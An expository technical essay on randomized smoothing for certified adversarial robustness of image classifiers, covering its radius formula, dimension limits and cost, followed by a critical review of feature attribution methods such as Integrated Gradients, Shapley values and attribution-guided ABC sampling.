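Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, the base classifier, and define the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P[f(x+\varepsilon)=c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let p be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class. If f also assigns x itself to that class, p is the conformance of f at x under Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that when p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than the certified radius,

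$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from considering an attacker who moves the input by δ and also designs the base classifier. The only restriction is that the classifier must give the winning answer on 99% of the noisy copies of x, so the attacker chooses which 1% get a different answer.

Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. At a point x + z, the new density divided by the old one is

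$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot z}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the move. The failures that gain most are therefore those furthest out in that direction. The attacker does best by putting all of them there, so the failing region is a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary is 2.33σ from x. After the move, the original winner's share is Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.25, a move of 0.3 reduces it from 99% to 87%, and a move of 0.58 reduces it to half. No other arrangement of the failures makes the share fall faster.

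This is the flat-boundary formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. It gives only an estimate for the original network but a proven minimum distance for the vote, whatever the shape of the network's boundaries.

The noise limits how fast the vote can change, so this result doesn't conflict with the covering argument, in which excluding every failure around a digit image took at least 2^784 tests. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so a single ball around x is enough and the tester only has to estimate one probability at its centre. But the tester can't choose the ball's size freely, because it depends on σ and p.

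If the tester knows only the share, no formula can guarantee a distance larger than R. For any change longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same share whose vote is different after the change.

### The user has to deploy the vote

The base classifier can still fail arbitrarily close to the photograph x. If it gives the wrong answer only inside a tiny ball next to x, almost none of the noisy copies land there and the vote is unaffected, but an attacker who knows where the ball is can fool the base classifier. A company that certifies the vote and then deploys the base classifier alone therefore has no guarantee for the classifier it deployed.

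On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per prediction and was right 65% of the time. The procedure abstains if the leading class is not clearly ahead, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to cause an abstention by moving the input almost as far as the certified radius. The exact vote still has the same winner there, but it may be so close to a tie that the sampled vote abstains.

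Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Noisy photographs look very different from ordinary ones, so the base classifier has to learn from noisy examples. More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of the vote, but makes the images harder to classify. The table shows the original ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the fraction of test images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

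| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

For scale, a change of length 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

### A unanimous vote still gives a limited radius

Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then another 100,000 to estimate its share. They put the 99.9% Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that share into the formula for the radius. If all n copies in the second sample agree with the guess, the bound is 0.001^(1/n), or about 1 − 6.9/n. This is always below 1, so the radius stays finite even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

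| Copies, all in agreement | Radius in units of σ | Radius with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 1.09 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83 | 1.21 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million increases the radius by only 14%, and doubling it from 0.95 would take more than 500 trillion. The radius grows slowly because each increase requires evidence that failures are much rarer. A radius of 4σ requires evidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 noisy copies fail. Cohen and colleagues say this takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.

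More noise raises the limit, since doubling σ doubles every radius in the table. But the base classifier then has to give the same answer on almost all of the much noisier copies, which is usually the harder part.

Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so among 50,000 certified images, up to 50 on average could have a false radius.

### What the radius is worth on a large image

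The radius formula doesn't contain the input dimension d, so a small image and a large one get the same Euclidean radius if the noise and the vote are the same. However, an attacker who changes each of the d values by t moves the input a distance of t√d, which grows with the size of the image. A radius of 0.95 therefore covers a change of 4.4/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.62/255 for a photograph with 150,528 values.

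Ordinary image files store colours in whole steps of 1/255. Changing every value of the photograph by one step moves it a distance of 1.52, well outside the certified radius. The certificate covers one-step changes to at most about 39% of the values at once.

Researchers often test attacks that can change every value by up to 8/255. A guarantee against these attacks needs a radius of 12.2 for the photograph. Even with 100,000 unanimous copies, σ would have to be about 3.2, over three times the full range from black to white. The CIFAR-10 image would need a σ of about 0.46.

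A limit on each value separately is one of a family of distance measures called ℓq norms. (The papers write p instead of q.) To compute the ℓq length of a change, raise the size of each value's change to the power q, add up the results and take the q-th root. Euclidean length is the case q = 2. As q goes to infinity, the length becomes the largest change to any single value, written ℓ∞. For q of at least 2, a Euclidean radius R guarantees an ℓq radius of

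$$R\,d^{\,1/q-1/2}.$$

| Distance measure | Dependence on d | Guarantee for CIFAR-10 with R = 0.95 | Guarantee for the photograph with R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (q = 2) | none | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| q = 4 | d^(−1/4) | 0.128 | 0.048 |
| Largest single change (q = ∞) | d^(−1/2) | 0.017 | 0.0024 |

### Would a different kind of noise help?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give similarly natural guarantees for other distance measures. Three papers from 2020 showed that, under fairly broad conditions, no choice of noise can remove the guarantee's dependence on dimension for ℓq distances with q above 2.

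Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, study noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric distribution. Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all the values, like the one that distinguished vertical lines from horizontal ones by their brightness. The noise in this sum has standard deviation σ√d. An attacker who adds t to every value shifts the sum by td, so a t of order σ/√d is enough to change the vote. The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian.

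For some noise, even the Euclidean radius shrinks as the dimension d grows. Kumar and colleagues show that the radius must be below 2b/√d if the noise is uniform between −b and b. They also retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with noise of different shapes and found that the shape had almost no effect on the winning share at a given σ, so changing the shape did not compensate for the smaller radius by making the votes much more decisive.

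*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. The guarantee must hold for every possible base classifier, given a fixed gap between the top two classes' shares of the vote. If each pixel value may change by up to a fixed amount, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually obscures the image as d grows. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the Euclidean radius by √d is already almost optimal.

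The most general result, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), covers even noise that varies from one input to the next. It requires only that some classifier can still distinguish inputs a fixed distance apart after the noise is applied. The ℓq radius is then at most of the order of d^(1/q − 1/2) for q above 2, and at most of constant order for q between 1 and 2.

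These results limit what a tester can prove from the vote shares, not how robust a classifier can be. Yang and colleagues suggest that collecting more information about the base classifier might get around the limit. One method that did this existed at the time, but it was 100 times slower. They also leave open whether a scheme designed for many classes could do better, although the usual certificates compare only the top two classes and are subject to the same limit.

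The laws also take σ as given. But averaging over neighbouring pixels removes noise, as with the enlarged digits, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can therefore tolerate more of it. If σ can grow in proportion to √d without changing the vote, the guaranteed change per value doesn't shrink as d grows.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 images at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. With σ fixed at 0.12, raising the resolution made the networks so much better at classifying noisy images that the certified radii increased even for q above 2. But when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the Euclidean radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the guarantee per value fell by nearly the factor of 7 that the formula predicts. People usually collect larger images because the task needs the extra detail, so the added pixels are not just redundant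 copies.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) does this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images vary most. The classifier keeps only those directions, adds noise along them, reconstructs an image and classifies it. Changes in the discarded directions have no effect, so the certified region is a cylinder with radius R in the kept directions and no limit in the others.

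Pfrommer and colleagues report that their certified regions for CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers are larger in volume than those of earlier methods "by many orders of magnitude". They also show that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to attacks along the directions the method discards, so the method removes a real weakness.

Volume is a misleading measure of this gain, though. A ball of radius 0.95 fills about 10^−3,534 of the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images, and increasing its radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. The projection doesn't increase the radius in the kept directions, which an attacker can still use. One of them is usually close to overall brightness, so the guarantee against a small change to every value may improve very little.

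Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two interleaved half-images, smooth them separately and add up the votes. If the winning class has shares p₁ and p₂ in the two halves, the radius for the whole image is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)+\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

With equal shares, this is √2 times the ordinary radius for the same share. But each half has only half the pixels, so its vote may be less decisive. If the whole image would win 99% of the vote, each half has to win more than 95% for the method to give a larger radius. For a classifier that only adds up brightness, on an evenly lit image, the drop in vote share exactly cancels the √2 gain. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are often similar, so using half the image may reduce the vote share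 less than this, and Xia and colleagues report improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

They motivate the method by saying that the Euclidean radius shrinks as 1/√d, which is true only if the noise shrinks too. The bound they rely on multiplies 5/√d by the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that ball's radius grows as σ√d, so the product stays near 5σ. The graph showing the decline uses σ = 1/√d, which shrinks as d grows.

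### Getting larger radii from the same vote

Two methods from 2025 improve the radius without changing how it depends on dimension. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image, since the best level varies widely. An attacker might try to change the chosen level, so a first vote selects it and certifies a radius within which the choice stays the same. A second vote classifies the image with that noise and certifies a radius for the class, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, each prediction takes about 60% more computation.

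*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) makes better use of the runner-up class's share of the vote. The simple formula assumes that every vote the winner doesn't get goes to a single rival. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the formula treats the rival as having 55% and certifies nothing. A formula that uses both actual shares certifies a radius of 0.58σ.

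But the tester then needs confidence bounds for several classes at once. With 1,000 classes and a total error of 0.1%, the standard correction allows each bound an error of only one in a million. Delattre and colleagues group the unlikely classes together, so that a few bounds are enough. They also argue that earlier work on radii of this type, including Voráček's, divided the error incorrectly. A second improvement uses a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change, the kind of extra information Yang and colleagues recommended.

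### Reducing the cost

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and they certified only 500 photographs. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 images at that rate would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

RRISE trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the original image. A user then runs the surrogate once instead of running the base classifier on up to 10,000 noisy copies. The tester compares the surrogate's predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of images and chooses a safety margin m large enough to cover any overestimate on nearly all of them. If the surrogate predicts a vote share q_A, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q_A − m).

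Across several image collections, certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of the result from sampling. After about 100,000 queries, the computation saved exceeds the computation used for the initial sampling and training. But the fixed margin limits how large the radius can be. With a margin of 0.03, for example, the radius cannot exceed 1.88σ, whereas sampling gives 3.81σ when all 100,000 copies agree.

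The guarantee is also weaker than that of ordinary smoothing. It holds with high probability for a new image drawn from the same source as the calibration images, so it could fail more often for some kinds of image. It doesn't cover an image that an attacker has already altered, because that image doesn't come from the same source. The certificate for a clean photograph shows that the sampled vote would resist small changes to the photograph, but not that the surrogate would.

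*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses altered inputs directly. Its proxy certificate, ProxC, approves or rejects an image after a single noisy run, for example by checking whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. The paper sets the threshold so that, on average over future images, at most 5% are approved even though an attacker has changed the decision. This holds for any alteration within the chosen radius, as long as the clean originals resemble the calibration images. The rate can still exceed 5% for some classes.

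The table shows their ImageNet results for a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5. The runs include the 50 noisy copies used to decide the label.

| Method | Images certified | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy first, smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

The combined method certifies more images than smoothing alone because the proxy approves some that smoothing can't certify.

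The savings would look smaller against a more efficient version of smoothing. At this radius, the winning class needs only 61% of the vote. After the first 50 copies have picked the label, seven more that all agree with it are enough to establish that share with 95% confidence. A sequential test like Voráček's could therefore certify many of the easy images with far fewer than 2,000 runs, while still giving a guarantee for each image rather than an average.

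## Do a few features carry most of a decision?

An attribution is a number that measures how much a feature contributed to the network's output. A few features often have much larger attributions than the rest, but changing the others may still affect the decision, and attributions are an unreliable guide to how a network behaves near an input. Jha and colleagues sample mainly the features with large attributions because they expect changes to the others to make little difference.

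### Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the network's score changes with one feature. It fails when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature is the only reason the score isn't 0.

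Their method, Integrated Gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. For a score F, the attribution of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient along the line is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

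IG satisfies a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

If the network gives a photograph a "sailboat" score of 0.95 and an all-black baseline 0.01, IG's attributions add up to the difference, 0.94. This doesn't show that IG has divided the 0.94 correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method whose attributions always add up to the difference in scores passes a completeness test trivially.

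### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. For a classifier, one switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages over every possible order. With d features, this gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S)\big],$$

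where F(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare Shapley values and IG on a score equal to the smaller of two features. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the score rises from 0 to 1. Switching either feature first leaves the score at 0, and switching the other then raises it to 1, so each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5. Along IG's straight line from the baseline to the input, the first feature is always the smaller one, so IG attributes 1 to it and 0 to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

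The choice matters for a conformance check, though. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" when the score is above 0.5. Lowering the second feature from 3 to 2.9 has no effect, so its IG attribution of zero is right for small changes. But the attribution is wrong for replacement, because setting the feature to its baseline value changes the decision.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the change in score, features missing from the input get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the network changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same. But calculating Shapley values exactly for a photograph with 150,528 input values would involve 2^150,528 combinations of features.

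Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values quickly. It works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's contribution among the units that feed into it and treating the non-linear parts of the network as linear. It also assumes that features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that DeepLIFT, the method DeepSHAP extends, gives biased estimates of Shapley values.

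### One plot and two objections

Jha and colleagues support their claim of feature concentration with a single plot of the size of IG attributions on ImageNet, ordered from smallest to largest. The curve stays low for most features and rises steeply in the top few percent.

The plot shows how large individual attributions are, not how much of the total the top features account for. Suppose the top 1% of a photograph's 150,528 values have an average attribution of 0.01 and the rest average 0.0002. The curve would rise fiftyfold at the right-hand end, but the top 1% would account for only about a third of the total.

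A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Jha and colleagues doubted that IG attributions are sparse in general, writing that they typically look sparse on digits and clothing images with black backgrounds, but not on ImageNet. This is partly because IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets exactly zero, whatever the network does. Another reviewer warned that an all-zero baseline makes it impossible to highlight black pixels. About four-fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, yet they can decide the label, since a few bright strokes on the left of a 3 turn it into an 8.

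The first reviewer also objected to a sentence about robust models, saying that a robust model could easily place significant attribution on many input dimensions. An early abstract of *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Network* (Jha, 2019) also contains the phrase "feature concentration observed in robust models". The published abstract omits this phrase, and the paper makes the broader claim that "deep learning models" in general show concentration.

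### Does adversarial training concentrate attributions?

Some evidence supports the narrower claim. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. They measured the concentration of feature attributions with the Gini index, which is 0 when all attributions are the same size and close to 1 when a single feature has all the attribution. They also tried L1 regularization, which penalizes the total size of a network's weights.

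The table gives the average increase in the Gini index of IG attributions, compared with ordinary training.

| Data | Increase with adversarial training | Loss of accuracy | Increase with L1 regularization | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushrooms (table of traits) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
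| Spam emails (table of counts) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

DeepSHAP gave similar increases of 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST. If a fraction q of the features share all the attribution equally, the index is 1 − q, so an increase of 0.06 is like going from 20% of the features to 14%. The effect is real, but too small to make a decision spread over thousands of pixels depend on a handful.

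Chalasani and colleagues explain the effect only for one-layer networks, where a feature's attribution is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline. Adversarial training lets an attacker shift every feature by up to ε. If a feature's average value differs between the two classes by less than 2ε, the attacker can erase the difference, so training tends to shrink that feature's weight. For deep networks the evidence is experimental, and none of it comes from ImageNet.

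### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"A few features carry the decision" could mean any of the following:

- Only a few features have large attributions.
- Changing all the other features leaves the decision alone.
- Near the input, the decision depends on only a few directions.

Consider a classifier that averages 1,000 features and outputs "yes" if the average is above 0.5. Every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, so attribution is spread evenly, at 0.001 per feature. If a tester keeps any ten features and sets the rest to 0, the average falls to 0.01 and the decision changes. Yet the classifier's behaviour is one-dimensional, because it depends only on the average.

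This classifier also supports the reviewer's point about robust models. The shortest change that flips its decision lowers every feature by 0.5 and has a Euclidean length of 15.8. If a classifier uses only one feature, a change of length 0.5 flips its decision. Spreading the decision over all the features makes it about 32 times as robust.

Large attributions on a few features don't guarantee that the rest can be removed without changing the decision either. Suppose one strong feature adds 0.1 to a score and 1,000 weak ones add 0.0009 each, for a total of 1. The threshold is again 0.5. The strong feature's attribution is 111 times as large as any other, so a plot of the attributions would rise steeply at the end. Setting the strong feature to 0 only lowers the score to 0.9, but setting all the weak ones to 0 lowers it to 0.1 and changes the decision.

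How much the weak features matter depends on the perturbation distribution. As with the classifier that adds up brightness, independent noise has little effect. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weak feature moves the score by only about 0.003, but lowering them all together by 0.56 flips the decision. A tester who changes weak features one at a time, or adds independent noise, would wrongly conclude that they can be ignored in an attack.

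The best evidence for low-dimensional behaviour is that decision boundaries are nearly flat around many images. If the boundary is flat, only one direction affects the decision. But that direction can involve every pixel, as it does when a classifier uses the average pixel value, and a method that picks out individual pixels will not find it. So a low effective dimension is not evidence that a few features determine most of the decision.

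### Changing the top pixels, or all the others

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) tests highly ranked pixels in both ways. It introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels enough to preserve a network's output, and compares it with IG and other attribution methods.

One experiment on 100 ImageNet photographs deliberately changed only the top 5% of pixels, by at most 8/255 each. Depending on which method ranked the pixels, this flipped 85.2% to 98.8% of decisions for one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and 56.5% to 71.8% for another, DeiT-III-B/16. These percentages can't be fractions of 100 images, but they fit totals of 81 for ViT-B/16 and 85 for DeiT-III-B/16. IG's pixels gave the highest rate on both networks, and SEAMS's gave the lowest, tied with one other method on DeiT-III-B/16.

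The experiment had no control with randomly chosen pixels, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the ranking. By Fawzi and colleagues' rule for random subspaces, an attacker limited to a random 5% of the dimensions could still flip a linear classifier, with a change about 4.5 times as long as the shortest one that would work using all the dimensions. Flipping a decision by changing the top pixels shows that those pixels matter, but the others may matter too.

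Another test by Trędowicz and colleagues comes closer to that question. They kept only the top-ranked pixels, filled in the rest by interpolation, and measured the probability the network still assigned to the class. This test did include random pixels. The table shows the results for two smaller networks, with each ranking computed from the network it was tested on.

| Network | Pixels kept | Chosen by IG | Chosen at random | Chosen by SEAMS |
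|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 10% | 28.3% | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | 20% | 74.9% | 66.1% | 81.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 10% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 67.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 20% | 72.9% | 61.7% | 78.7% |

With 10% of the pixels, a random selection easily beat IG's on one network and nearly matched it on the other. This is partly an artefact of interpolation, which works best with pixels scattered evenly over the image. Natural images are also highly redundant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) point out in *Sampling Matters in Explanations* that people can still recognise objects when 80% of the pixels are missing.

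What fills the rest of the image can matter more than which pixels are kept. On ten photographs, SEAMS kept an average of 1.7% of the image for ViT-S/16. The class probability averaged 93% when a heavily blurred copy of the photograph filled the rest, but 68% when plain grey did. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, it was 100% with the blur and 26% with grey. The network needed sharp detail in only a few pixels, but it still relied on the coarse picture everywhere else.

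The sufficient pixels also depend on the network. SEAMS masks from repeated runs on the same network had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, while correlations between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny masks were only 0.27 to 0.33. So a tester can't assume that the important pixels for one network are the same for another.

### How far can a tester trust attributions?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what IG and exact Shapley values can reveal about behaviour near an input. The result applies to all methods that satisfy completeness and also treat features separately when the score is a sum of separate functions of each. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a simple network that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about the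 behaviour.

This happens because these attributions also depend on the score far from the input, near the baseline. For example, if the score for a single feature x is x(2 − x), it is 0 at both the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 0. But at the input, the score falls by about 0.02 for every 0.01 that x rises. The ordinary gradient measures this fall correctly, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for small enough changes.

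The theorem covers all sufficiently flexible networks, but attributions might work better on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if changing it would affect the output much. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing. Simpler local methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the researchers checked only ten sampled pixels per image. If the sample is random, it includes a pixel from the top 1% only about 10% of the time, so the image result is weak evidence about the few largest attributions.

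More recent results are mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the measured effect of changing each one. The sizes of the attributions and effects had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28, and the attributions did not significantly predict the direction of the effect. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites earlier work that removed highly ranked features, retrained the networks, and found that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. Later work showed, however, that the choice of values used to replace the removed features can distort such tests.

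Training can also affect attributions. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on photographs with added noise and altered brightness, its gradient-based explanations became visibly worse. They think the network had learned to ignore the noisy copies that such methods use.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common measures of attributions can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Two of the three are sufficiency, which keeps only the chosen features, and comprehensiveness, which removes them. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its score if at least one of two strawberries is visible and 0.4 if a leaf is visible. Under sufficiency, one strawberry looks more important than the leaf, since keeping only that strawberry gives 0.6 and keeping only the leaf gives 0.4. Comprehensiveness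 reverses the order, because removing one strawberry leaves the full score unchanged and removing the leaf lowers it by 0.4.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network many times on altered inputs. To test whether the lowest-ranked 95% of a photograph's pixels matter, a tester can hold the top 5% fixed and redraw the rest from the chosen perturbation distribution. As with any conformance estimate, 738 runs are enough for an error of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence. Another 738 runs with a random 5% held fixed would show whether fixing the top-ranked pixels preserves the network's decision more often.

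## How does attribution-guided sampling work?

Attribution-guided sampling makes altered copies of an input by setting features to baseline values, mostly choosing the features that seem to influence the decision most. It can find one decisive feature among hundreds of irrelevant ones within a few samples. But its score can be higher or lower than the conformance a tester would get by choosing features uniformly.

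### The algorithm

To compute an ABC score, Jha and colleagues start with a trained network, an input x and a number of samples S. They then take five steps:

1. Compute the attribution A_j of every feature.
2. Run the network on x and record its decision. (The attributions refer to the logit of this class.)
3. Divide each attribution by the feature's value x_j, and turn the results into probabilities:

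$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}.$$

4. Make S copies of x, replacing feature j with its baseline value with probability P_j.
5. Run the network on the copies and report the fraction that get the original decision.

Unlike a plain conformance check, Integrated Gradients needs the network's gradients, so someone who can only query an online service can't compute the score this way.

In slides on the method, Jha and colleagues add Wald's sequential test. They illustrate early stopping with an example in which seven of ten copies keep the decision, and point out that the first four, three of which keep it, already suggest the outcome. But four copies are very weak evidence, since the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for three out of four is 0.19 to 0.99.

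### How many features does each copy change?

The fourth step could mean that one feature is changed per copy, or that every feature gets its own random draw. The paper's instruction elsewhere to select a feature and change it suggests the first reading. (The paper also describes changing the feature so as to flip the label, which, taken literally, would make every score 0.) Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) seem to use the second reading in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems.

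The probabilities add up to 1, so separate draws also replace one feature per copy on average. If no feature has a large share of the probability, about 37% of the copies have no changes, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 have more than five.

Neither reading fits the yawl example, where Jha and colleagues mask the top 0.2% and top 4% of attributions. In a photograph with 150,528 values, that would be about 300 and 6,000 values. Changing a single value rarely changes how a photograph is classified, so their experiments probably changed many features at once.

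The number of features changed in each copy can greatly affect the score. The classifier that averages 1,000 features answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5. For an input in which every feature is 1, the score is 1 if each copy sets 499 features to 0, but 0 if each copy sets 500 features to 0. A published ABC score is hard to reproduce or interpret without this number.

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019), a related paper from the same group, describes a method that uses no random sampling. The method ranks the features with positive attributions, masks the top few together, then masks more until the decision changes. The result is the fraction of features it had to mask. The paper also states a theorem that if masking some combination of the top features changes the decision, masking all of them does too. The theorem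 assumes monotonicity, which can fail when the network gives the input and the baseline the same label. Masking half the features may then change the decision, and masking the rest may change it back.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when the score 4a + 2b + c + d − 5 is above 0. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the score is 3. With a baseline of all zeros, the attributions are 4, 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 8, the difference between 3 and the baseline's score of −5. Every feature has the value 1, so dividing each attribution by its feature's value changes nothing, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

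Setting a to 0 lowers the score to −1 and changes the decision. Setting b to 0 leaves a score of 1, and setting c or d to 0 leaves a score of 2. If each copy changes one feature, the ABC score is 0.5, because guided sampling picks a in half of the copies. Picking all four features equally often would give 0.75.

If we add 996 features that the classifier ignores, each with the value 1, their attributions are zero, so guided sampling never picks them and the ABC score stays at 0.5. Uniform sampling picks feature a only once in 1,000 copies, so its result rises to 0.999.

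The table also shows the results when every feature gets its own draw, with one change per copy on average.

| Changes per copy | Guided, 4 features | Uniform, 4 features | Guided, 1,000 features | Uniform, 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Separate draw for each feature | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.999 |

With 1,000 features, a tester who draws 738 uniform copies has a 48% chance of never changing feature a, and so never seeing a failure. The estimate of the average is still accurate, since a result of 1.00 is only 0.001 too high. But missing the failure matters if the tester wants to know whether any single feature can change the decision. Guided sampling will almost certainly find the failure within ten copies.

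If each copy changes exactly one feature, though, the tester doesn't need to sample. There are only as many different copies as features, so the tester can run all of them and calculate the exact result for any choice of probabilities. The number of runs grows linearly with the input dimension rather than exponentially. A photograph with 150,528 values would take 150,528 runs, or about seven and a half minutes at 0.003 seconds each.

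### What the score measures without weights

ABC doesn't weight its samples, so weight collapse can't occur, however many features the input has. But without weights, the score measures conformance under ABC's own perturbation distribution rather than under uniform sampling. That distribution depends on the network and the input, and it favours the features most likely to matter.

This makes scores harder to compare. If two networks score 0.5 on the same photograph, one may depend on a single pixel, as in the example with 1,000 features, while many pixels can change the other's decision. Uniform sampling would show the difference.

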